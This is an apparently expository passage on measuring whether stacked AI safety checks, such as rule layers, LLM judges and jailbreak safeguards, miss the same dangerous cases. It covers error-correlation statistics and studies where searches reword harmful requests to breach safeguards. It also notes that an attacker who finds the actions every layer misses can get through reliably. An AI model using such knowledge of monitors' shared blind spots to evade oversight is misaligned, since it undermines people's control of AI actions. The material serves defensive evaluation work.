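*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

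Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

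These agreement rates don't transfer to a layer that only stops or passes a case. Such a layer can be wrong about a dangerous order only by passing it, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Because this is true whether they share 10 misses or 100, the useful measure is how often both are wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that the two quantities can differ widely. When several of its 15 models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. The agreement hurts a majority vote, which scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If any layer could veto an input, the 1.6% would matter more than the 87%, because a harmful input would get through only when every layer missed it.

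Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA that corrects for accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. For plain two-way verdicts, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

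Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the hospital's layers share 46 misses, they both catch 846 dangerous orders, so observed agreement is 0.892. Expected agreement is 0.82, so error consistency is (0.892 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.4. This equals φ, as it always does when the layers have equal miss rates. If the miss rates differ, error consistency is closer to zero than φ.

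Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Better models can still reduce joint misses. If both of the hospital's layers improved from a 10% to a 5% miss rate while φ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, joint misses would fall from 46 to 31. That is a drop of about a third, compared with three quarters under the product rule.

### How often language models are wrong together

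Studies that record only whether each model was right or wrong are more useful for stop-or-pass layers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on four sets of 1,000 items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers ten models that judged which of two answers was better. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) compares failures on programming tasks.

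| Study | Task | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another (two test sets, three possible answers) | 0.39 and 0.35 |
| Kohli | Which of two hypotheses explains a situation | 0.33 |
| Kohli | Which of two replies is better | 0.44 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Which of two answers is better | 0.21 |
| *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* | Programming tasks | 0.41 |

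Two hospital layers with 10% miss rates and a correlation in this range would share between 29 and 50 misses, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. This is only a rough guide, because none of these tasks involves stopping something dangerous. Direct tests on stacks of safety checks, such as Yang's, are better evidence for that.

The title of Kohli's paper comes from a formula for the effective number of independent votes in a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ:

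effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging the votes reduces random error, so it suits majority votes better than vetoes. The judges were each wrong about 32% of the time. At that rate, 2.18 independent judges would all be wrong on about 86 of the 1,000 items, and nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong. The nine judges in the panel were all wrong on 51 items.

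Choosing models from different companies helped little. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24, so changing the model reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it.

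Kohli also checked whether difficulty explained the shared errors. Each test item came with 100 human labels, so Kohli used human disagreement as a measure of difficulty and sorted the items into three groups. Shuffling each judge's errors within these groups leaves shared difficulty as the only connection between judges. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06 after the shuffle, so Kohli concludes that difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation.

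This doesn't contradict the Eckhardt–Lee model, because difficulty in that model means difficulty for a particular kind of layer. An item can be easy for people and hard for language models, so an auditor who asks pharmacists which orders are difficult may not learn which ones several language models will miss together.

Evidence from programming tasks also suggests that problems two models both fail are harder than those only one fails. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* describes advice that researchers drew from one model's reasoning and gave to a second model. With it, the second model solved 47% of the problems that it alone had failed, compared with 21% of those that both had failed.

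People may share fewer errors than language models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but drew ten labels at random from the pool for each item. This method treats the annotators as interchangeable and could miss errors that particular people share.

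### Predicting which models will fail together

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to pick dissimilar models from ordinary text before running an expensive test. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together rather than separately. Texts that share many patterns compress better together. To remove the effect of using the same characters equally often, they repeated the measurement on scrambled copies of the responses and kept only the part of the saving not explained by the scrambled copies.

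Tieman and Markou then looked at how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. After controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning, they found that pairs with less similar text shared fewer errors on all ten. The chance-corrected rate of shared errors fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. When they sorted pairs by similarity in meaning alone, the rate barely changed.

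The average rank correlation was only −0.22, so the method is at best a way to shortlist models. The outcome also combines how often both models are wrong with how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Only the first matters for a stop-or-pass layer, and Tieman and Markou acknowledge that they haven't separated the two. They also haven't tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system more reliable.

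### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared errors is training data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same house-price data and found positive correlations between the errors of every pair. On a set of small photographs, the errors of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were similar to each other but only weakly related to those of other kinds of model. So different methods trained on the same data don't necessarily make the same mistakes, which supports Littlewood and Miller's argument. Error correlations were more widespread among eight language models trained further on the same financial news sentences. The researchers attribute this to the models' similar architecture, although the models probably also learned from much of the same text beforehand.

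A rule layer has no training data, but it can share a source with the model layer. If a widely used drug reference lists the wrong maximum dose, a pharmacist may copy the error into the rules, and the language model may have learned it from the same reference.

Errors also spread when one layer supplies the labels for another. If the hospital trains a classifier on past orders and labels an order safe whenever the rule layer passed it, the classifier will learn that the rule layer's misses are safe. It is then not an independent check on the rule layer.

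The same problem can affect the audit itself. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because each grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kohli avoided a newer test set because some of its reference answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, and the panel included models from both families. If a language model decides which orders were dangerous, the misses it shares with the model layer won't appear in the results.

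Layers can also depend on the same input processing. If one program prepares every order for both the rule layer and the model layer and drops the patient's weight, both will judge the order without it, however different their methods are. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a similar case in models that had to satisfy many requirements in one answer, such as a certain number of sentences. Failures on different requirements were mostly close to independent, with an average correlation below 0.1. But when a model wrote the wrong number of sentences, every requirement that depended on the sentence count failed at once. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for such common causes and change their designs to remove them, and standards for safety-critical software call for similar work.

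Finally, both layers may follow the same ambiguous policy. If the hospital's policy is to "reduce the dose in kidney disease", with no severity threshold, the person who writes the rules and the person who writes the prompt may both apply it only to severe cases. Knight and Leveson concluded that flaws in their requirements had not caused the shared failures, partly because an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities.

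Kohli's results may include an example of this. Judges had to say whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all items. The models may use "contradiction" more broadly than the human annotators did, in which case a clearer definition in the prompt might help. An auditor can find this kind of error only if the ground truth comes from people who know what the policy was meant to say. If the hospital's pharmacists also apply the kidney rule only to severe cases, they will label the other orders as safe, and the audit won't count those orders as misses.

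## Testing whether two layers fail independently

To test two layers for independence, an auditor runs both on the same labelled dangerous cases and counts how many cases both miss. Yang did this with the rule layer of 174 text patterns and four model judges, recorded as GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The test cases were 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take through its tools. The layers should stop 560, allow 379, and only warn about the other 180, which the analysis leaves out.

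The study is a preprint by a single author, who also developed the rule layer, and most of the test cases come from the same project. No adversary searched for actions that would get past the layers. Yang found only one earlier study that measured how the errors of stacked safety checks correlate.

### Counting the shared misses

If a review verdict counts as a catch, the rule layer missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%) and Opus missed 59 (10.5%). A two-by-two table shows how these misses overlap.

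| | Opus missed | Opus caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules missed | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Rules caught | 52 | 433 | 485 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

The product rule predicts 75 × 59 / 560 = 7.9 joint misses, and the layers had 7. The ratio of observed to predicted joint misses is 0.89, close to the 1 that independence would give.

Haiku also missed 59 actions. If Haiku and Opus failed independently, we would expect them to share 6.2 misses, but they shared 29, or 4.7 times as many. So although Haiku was slightly more accurate than the rule layer, it was a much worse layer to pair with Opus.

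The table can include only cases on which both layers gave a verdict, so an auditor should check what the missing cases have in common. When Yang later ran the layers on another team's test cases, a platform filter stopped every response from Haiku on 40 of them, and those 40 are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Measuring the overlap

The error correlation φ comes straight from the table:

φ = (both missed × both caught − only first missed × only second missed) / √(product of the four totals)

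The phi coefficient for the rules and Opus is (7 × 433 − 68 × 52) / √(75 × 485 × 59 × 501), or −0.015. For Haiku and Opus it is 0.43.

As the hospital example showed, φ can't reach 1 if the layers have different miss rates. If p₁ is the lower rate and p₂ the higher one, putting the largest possible joint miss rate, p₁, into the definition of φ gives

φ_max = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

This limit matters for the GPT-5.5 judge, which missed only eight actions if review verdicts count as catches. Opus missed six of those eight. Their φ is 0.25, and the highest value their miss rates allow is 0.35. Dividing φ by that maximum gives 0.72, which better reflects that the two layers share six of eight possible misses.

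Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, show how restrictive the limit is in medical research. In a study with equal numbers of treated and untreated patients, φ between treatment and death could reach 1 only if exactly half of all the patients died. They note that φ/φ_max needs caution when the two rates are far apart, and they prefer the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (both missed × both caught) / (only first missed × only second missed)

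The odds ratio is 1 under independence and has no upper limit. It is 0.86 for the rules and Opus and 15.2 for Haiku and Opus. Haiku and Opus had 4.7 times as many joint misses as independence predicts, a much smaller ratio than 15.2, so an auditor who reports the odds ratio should also give the counts.

### Ruling out chance

Even independent layers will rarely share exactly the predicted number of misses. Fisher's exact test shows how much of the difference chance could explain. It treats Opus's 59 misses as a random draw from the 560 actions and calculates the probability of each possible overlap with the rule layer's 75 misses. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, describes this as going through every table that has the same totals as the observed one.

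For the rules and Opus, the most likely overlap is 8, with a probability of 16%, and 7 is almost as likely. The p-value is the total probability of all overlaps at least as unlikely as the observed one. For this pair it is 0.84, so the data give no reason to suspect a correlation. For Haiku and Opus, the p-value is less than one in a billion.

Five layers make ten pairs to test, and each test at the 5% level adds another chance of a false positive. Yang used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. After the correction, all six pairs of judges were significantly correlated, but none of the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge were.

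### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also expresses each result as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. These imaginary layers all have the miss rate g, the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. If n of them were independent, they would all miss a case with probability gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives

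n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125, and g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119. Their logarithms are −4.38 and −2.13, and the ratio of these, n, is 2.06, so the pair did slightly better than two independent layers would. For Haiku and Opus, n is only 1.32.

The score n is lowest when the two layers overlap as much as possible, meaning that the weaker layer also misses everything the better layer misses. The joint miss rate then equals the better layer's miss rate, p₁, and n is ln(p₁)/ln(g). This floor is 1 if the miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. For the rules and Opus it is 1.06. An auditor should always report the floor, because a score of 1.7 would be good for layers with similar miss rates but could mean complete overlap for layers with very unequal ones.

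The table below gives the results for every pair, this time with review verdicts counted as misses.

| Pair | Predicted joint misses | Observed | φ | Equivalent layers (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 0.04 | 1.88 (1.08) |
| Rules + Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 0.05 | 1.86 (1.01) |
| Rules + Opus | 8.5 | 7 | −0.02 | 2.09 (1.06) |
| Rules + Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | −0.01 | 2.03 (1.09) |
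| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 0.41 | 1.34 (1.07) |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 0.40 | 1.34 (1.02) |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 0.33 | 1.44 (1.17) |
| Haiku + Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 0.45 | 1.32 (1.05) |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 0.50 | 1.30 (1.09) |
| Opus + Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 0.60 | 1.22 (1.15) |

The scale is logarithmic, so small differences can matter. The rules and Haiku score 1.86, close to 2, but they shared about a third more misses than the product rule predicts.

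Adding more judges helped less than adding the rules. All four judges together missed 19 actions, while the rule layer paired with any single judge missed between 7 and 14. All five layers together missed only two, which is too few to estimate the whole system's score precisely. The estimate is 2.77 equivalent layers (95% interval 2.14 to 3.81).

Equivalent layers differ from effective votes. The nine judges that Kohli rated at 2.18 effective votes amount to about 2.6 equivalent layers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also uses effective votes, and finds that even a unanimous verdict from its ten judges counts as only 3.51 independent votes.

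When Yang repeated the collection, the contrast between the two kinds of pair remained, but the miss rates of single judges changed. Sonnet missed 95 dangerous actions in the main collection and 21 with an older version. Opus missed 48 in one collection and 72 in another under the same recorded version. In the repeat with fixed model versions, pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and the rules paired with a judge scored between 1.88 and 2.18. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, scored between 1.26 and 1.34 with the other four, so choosing judges from different companies brought no clear benefit.

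An auditor should repeat the procedure on safe cases to find shared false alarms. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms. If the two layers were independent, they would share about one false alarm, but they shared six. All six were harmless network, monitoring or software-building commands that look like an attack. The two layers' misses were not significantly correlated.

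### Separating difficulty from other causes

A correlation between two layers' failures may mean only that some cases are hard for both. To check this, an auditor can sort the cases into groups of similar difficulty and apply the product rule within each group.

In the earlier hospital example, each layer missed half of the 200 hard orders and none of the others. Both layers missed the same 50 orders, while the product rule applied to all orders predicted 10. Applied to the hard orders alone, the rule predicts 100 × 100 / 200 = 50, so difficulty explains all 40 extra joint misses. If there had been 60 joint misses, difficulty would have explained 40 of the 50 extra ones, or 80%.

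The difficulty score must not use the verdicts of the two layers under test, because every joint miss would then automatically look like a hard case. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests safeguards on harmful requests to a language model, and scores each request's difficulty by how often it succeeds when the model has no safeguards. Across 15 pairs of safeguards, allowing for this difficulty cut the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171. Even two runs of the same attacks with no safeguard present had a correlation of 0.62, because the same requests tended to succeed both times.

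On agent actions, Yang's judges missed more of the same actions than they would have if they failed independently. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. The share of the extra joint misses that difficulty explained depended on which other layers the score included and on how review verdicts were counted.

| Layers used to score difficulty | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
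|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Adding the rule layer lowers the share explained by difficulty because that layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model. Yang concludes that the data can't determine this share, and that the unexplained remainder is not evidence of a particular shared flaw. Two judges missed the same action less often when its text was disguised, which is evidence against a shared weakness in detecting disguised commands, but the evidence is weak because there were very few joint misses.

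Stratifying can also reveal a correlation that doesn't show up in the combined data. Yang's test cases come from three sets. On the set of mostly cloud commands, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, while Opus missed one. On the other two sets, the rules did far better and Opus did worse, so combining the sets makes the two layers look more complementary than they are within each set. The rules and Opus had seven joint misses. The product rule predicts eight from the combined data, but only about four in total when it is applied to each set separately.

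Yang reports the corresponding odds ratios. For the rules and Opus, the odds ratio rises from 0.86 in the combined data to 2.18 after stratifying by test set. When the rules are paired with each of the four judges, the stratified odds ratios are between 1.74 and 3.96. None differs significantly from 1, but all four are in the direction of shared misses, which makes the near-zero correlations in the combined data less reassuring.

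### Why "no correlation detected" is not "independence shown"

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that an ordinary p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it. A high p-value may mean that the layers are independent, or that there were too few joint misses to tell.

There was too little data to test the rules and Opus reliably. Fisher's test would have found a significant correlation only if they had shared at least 14 misses. Thirteen shared misses would have been 65% more than the product rule predicts, but the p-value would still have been about 0.07. The test is conservative because it fixes the table's totals, and *TRIAGE*, a review of ways to assess medical AI, warns that this can reduce its power to detect a real association.

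An equivalence test checks whether any effect is too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the most common version. Researchers first choose lower and upper bounds between which they would consider an effect negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true effect lies below the lower bound and one against the hypothesis that it lies above the upper bound. They conclude that the effect is negligible only if they can reject both hypotheses. This reverses the usual burden of proof because the starting assumption, as *Equivalence Tests* explains, is that a meaningful effect exists.

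Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. Drug regulators use this rule to decide whether a new version of a drug is equivalent to the original. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' measurements must fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

Researchers have to fix the bounds before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose bounds just wide enough to include whatever interval they got. The choice also needs a practical reason. The hospital's managers might decide how many extra joint misses they could tolerate, then work out the corresponding odds ratio.

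Yang set the bounds for the odds ratio at 0.5 and 2. For the rules and Opus, an odds ratio of 2 would mean 13 joint misses instead of the predicted 7.9. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed. The interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79 for the rules and Opus, and from 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5. Three of the four pairs had so few joint misses that the interval would have been too wide to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1.

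The fourth pair, the rules and Sonnet, had enough data, but its interval extended below 0.5. If review verdicts count as misses, this pair passes without the correction for testing four pairs but fails with it.

Yang recorded the bounds before the test but after analysing an earlier collection of verdicts, so the choice was not blind. Yang kept the bounds even though one of the earlier odds ratios, 2.19, lay outside them.

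A second test required φ to lie between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairings of the rules with a judge passed. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, a pair Yang had included to check the test itself, also passed, despite an odds ratio of 8.5. The bound was useless here because GPT-5.5 had so few misses that its φ with Sonnet could not have exceeded 0.27, however closely their misses overlapped. Yang rejected the second test, as the plan required, and concluded that the study had not established independence.

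Larger tests could do better, but the better the layers are, the more dangerous cases an auditor needs to show that they fail independently. If two layers had the same miss rates as the rules and Opus and really were independent, an auditor would need roughly 1,600 dangerous cases for an 80% chance of showing that the odds ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. If each layer missed only 1% of dangerous cases, the auditor would need about 180,000. Butler and Finelli identified the same obstacle for life-critical software.

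### Independent layers can still be weak

A layer can also fail often even when its errors are independent of the other layer's. The rule layer missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on the cloud commands, which it was not designed for. Even if its errors on those commands were independent of a judge's, it would still let through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge missed.

On the other two sets, the rules missed only about 6%, but these figures make the rules look better than they are. Yang's project had tuned the rules on one set. For the other, the team had added rules whenever a case exposed a gap, and had kept that case in the set.

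These differences led Yang to withdraw a claim that a rule layer with a judge beats two judges. When review verdicts counted as misses, the rules with a judge were significantly better in all 12 comparisons on the set the team had used to patch the rules. On the cloud commands, they did better in only one of 12. The smaller test sets can't establish the difference in correlation on their own either. On each set, the rules with a judge had a higher number of equivalent layers than two judges did, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

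The toughest test used command-line code from another team's collection of risky programs. Of the 558 snippets that all the layers judged, the rules missed 431 and each of the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407, counting review verdicts as misses. To compare layers with such high miss rates, Yang scored each pair on a scale where 0 means their misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means they are independent. Pairs made up of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. On the main test cases, the rules paired with a judge had scored 0.86 to 1.10.

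The rule layer was still the better layer to pair with a judge on unfamiliar code, but its failures were clearly not independent of the judges' failures. Much of the overlap came from the difficulty of the cases. After stratifying by difficulty, the rules' correlation with Opus was still significant, but their correlations with the other two judges were not.

### Accuracy does not predict what a layer adds

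Developers usually test a layer by itself and report its accuracy. To see whether that accuracy predicts how much the layer improves a system, Yang started with three judges, found the cases all three missed, and counted how many an added layer caught. Four judges make four possible sets of three, so each added layer has four results. A verdict of "review" counts as a miss.

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Joint misses it caught |
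|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0, 3, 6, 13 |
| Separate blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2, 3, 2, 2 |

The rules and the judges had nearly the same miss rates, but the rules caught far more of what three judges had missed than a fourth judge did. The blocklist missed most dangerous actions but caught a few that all three judges had missed, so in one of the four arrangements it added more than a fourth judge did.

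The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but caught none of the joint misses. All four judges had already stopped every dangerous cloud command that the rules newly caught. This was only one set of rules, and most of its new catches came from one test set, so other rules might do better. But it shows that a supplier can truthfully report a large improvement in one layer that makes no difference to the whole system.

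The extra rules also increased the correlation between the layers. On the cloud commands, with review verdicts counted as catches, φ between the rules and Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27, even though the number of shared misses stayed at three. The rule layer now had fewer misses, so the shared ones made up a larger part of them. A rise in φ after an update therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more dangerous actions get through. Conversely, if an update made the rule layer miss more actions that the judges catch, φ would fall, but the system would be no safer.

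For this reason, Yang recommends using correlations to choose which layers to combine, and then measuring the joint misses of the complete system.

### How review verdicts change the results

The GPT-5.5 judge's miss rate depended heavily on how its many "review" verdicts were counted. Yang found that four other conclusions depended on the same choice.

- If review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 has the weakest correlations of any judge, between 0.15 and 0.25. If review counts as a miss, they are between 0.33 and 0.41, much closer to those of the other judges.
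- GPT-5.5 seems to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges missed. It blocked only 13 of them and returned "review" on the other eight.
- Pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude model seems to give more independence than pairing two Claude models, but about half of this advantage disappears when review counts as a miss.
- The rules with a judge significantly beat two judges in six of 12 comparisons if review counts as a catch, and in all 12 if it counts as a miss.

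The correlation changes because GPT-5.5 and Opus share six misses if review counts as a catch, but 27 if it counts as a miss. Opus let through many of the actions that GPT-5.5 sent to a person for review.

Yang had no data on human reviewers, so couldn't say which count was right. Yang gives the main results both ways and recommends that other evaluations do the same when one layer often defers. A hospital could go further by recording what its pharmacists decide in each review and counting a review as a catch only if the pharmacist stopped the order.

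### Uncorrelated scores do not show independent misses

Some researchers report low correlations between detectors without measuring whether the detectors miss the same cases. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a series of detectors that flag answers a language model may have got wrong. The detectors that need the least compute run first and pass the questions they can't settle to later ones.

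One detector uses token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each word or part of a word it generated. The others use the density of similar questions, the freshness of the information needed, the distance in meaning between the things a question mentions, and agreement with a reference answer. Liu measured the dependence between five pairs of these signals.

| Pair | Correlation | Distance correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Questions |
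|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and density | 0.119* | 0.143* | 0.008 | 401 |
| Entropy and freshness | −0.067 | not given | 0.015 | 500 |
| Entropy and distance in meaning | 0.054 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 790 |
| Entropy and reference agreement | 0.070 | not given | 0.012 | 790 |
| Density and distance in meaning | −0.086 | 0.156* | 0.003 | 401 |

An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level. Distance correlation and mutual information can detect nonlinear relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. The last pair seems to have such a relationship, since its distance correlation is significant but its ordinary correlation is not. Elsewhere the paper gives this pair a correlation of 0.000 and describes the two signals as perfectly independent, which contradicts the table.

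All of these values are small, and Liu uses them to justify a version of the product rule for the share of errors that the detectors together catch. But the table compares scores across all questions, including those the model answered correctly, while the product rule depends on whether the detectors miss the same wrong answers. Two detectors could have almost uncorrelated scores overall and still both miss the wrong answers that the model gives most confidently.

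Weak detectors can also easily have low correlations, because two random signals would be uncorrelated. A common measure of a detector's quality is the probability that it gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a test of common misconceptions, token entropy scored 0.599, reference agreement 0.582 and distance in meaning 0.518. On the 401 questions where Liu combined entropy, density and distance in meaning, the combination scored 0.601 and entropy alone scored 0.586.

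To test the detectors the same way as Yang's layers, a researcher would first have to choose a threshold for each detector to turn its scores into verdicts. The two-by-two table would then include only the questions the model answered wrongly.

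## When someone searches for inputs that get through

The correlations in the previous section come from fixed lists of cases, but an adversary can keep trying new dangerous actions. Under veto wiring, the ones that get through are those that every layer misses.

Only seven of 560 dangerous actions got past both Yang's rule layer and the Opus judge, and the correlation between the two layers' errors was close to zero. An attacker who found those seven actions could submit only them and get past both layers almost every time, even though the correlation would still be accurate for the 560 actions. Yang therefore warns that a score near two equivalent layers offers no protection against an attack aimed at the actions both layers miss.

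*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula to intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of a break-in. The formula's averages and covariance weight each attack by the probability that it comes next, and the attackers control those probabilities.

Suppose that 95% of past attacks were of a type that both detectors miss 0.5% of the time, and the other 5% were of a type that both miss 40% of the time. The joint miss rate is 2.5%. If the attackers switch entirely to the second type, it rises to 40%, although neither detector has changed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, which would reveal the 40% miss rate. But an auditor can do this only for types of attack that someone has already thought of.

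*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a ceiling on harm as the average harm when the adversary uses the most damaging available option for each input. Testers can rarely try every option, so the success rate of a real search is only a lower bound on this ceiling.

Another approach is to measure the adversary's effort. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measure it by the number of attempts needed, much as reliability engineers use the time until a machine fails. They studied a motor controller with three encrypted communication channels. Giving each channel its own key can greatly increase the effort needed, but it doesn't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption. Likewise, a second classifier layer adds little to the adversary's effort if whatever gets past the first layer also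 gets past the second.

### Three ways to count shared failures

The one earlier study that Yang found did use an adversary. In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards meant to keep a language model from answering harmful requests. They later revised the study as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and the results below come from the revision unless noted.

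A breach is a harmful answer that gets out despite the safeguards. The revision separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Request overlap is the share of harmful requests that breach both of two safeguards when someone searches against each one separately. The successful wordings can differ.
- Input overlap is the share of inputs that breach both safeguards when both receive exactly the same text. This corresponds to the joint miss rate in the earlier sections.
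- The system breach rate is the share of requests that breach the assembled system when someone searches against the whole of it.

In this invented example, two layers face 100 harmful requests, each of which can be worded in many ways.

| Situation | Request overlap | Input overlap | System breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request has one wording that only layer A misses and one that only layer B misses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
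| The same, but one wording in 100 gets past both layers, and the search always finds it | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Only one request ever gets through, but 90% of the test inputs are wordings of it | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Neither layer stops anything, and each search succeeds on a random half of the requests | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Any of the three quantities can be larger than either of the others, so none of them sets a limit on another.

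### Seven safeguards and two models

Alotaibi and colleagues tested seven safeguards. Two are filters that look for statistically unusual text. Two are probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, one early in its processing and one midway. The fifth is a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. The sixth adds an instruction encouraging the protected model to refuse, and the seventh has the model respond to several altered copies of the request and follows the majority of the responses. Neither of these last two stops a request itself.

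The protected models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small models from 2023. Llama 2 refuses requests much more readily than Vicuna. A search program reworded each of 100 harmful requests, working separately against each safeguard, and the researchers repeated every search three times. Another language model graded the answers. Its labels were imperfect, but the main comparison gave the same result when the researchers replaced the doubtful ones with a person's labels.

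With no safeguard, the program breached Vicuna on 74% of requests. Five of the safeguards made no measurable difference, with breach rates between 72% and 75%. The majority vote lowered the rate to 65%, and the guard model to 3%.

### The no-safeguard baseline

The first version of the study found a positive correlation between every pair of safeguards it could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. The researchers concluded that the safeguards fail together because they all protect the same model.

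The revision added a control that undermined this explanation. The researchers ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The correlation of 0.62 from the previous section is the average over the three pairs of runs, which had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564. Because there was no safeguard, this correlation must come from the requests, the search and the grading.

This baseline serves the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. None of the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model was distinguishable from two runs with no safeguards installed. Their request-level correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, but only five pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, and the three baseline values differ by up to 0.094. Without the baseline, these correlations would suggest that the safeguards share blind spots.

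The safeguards still aren't independent, since a correlation of 0.6 is well above zero. But the experiment gives no reason to attribute the shared failures to particular combinations of safeguards. Most of the association comes from difficulty. The adjustment described in the previous section removes 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs, and a statistical model in which difficulty is the only shared factor accounts for 83%.

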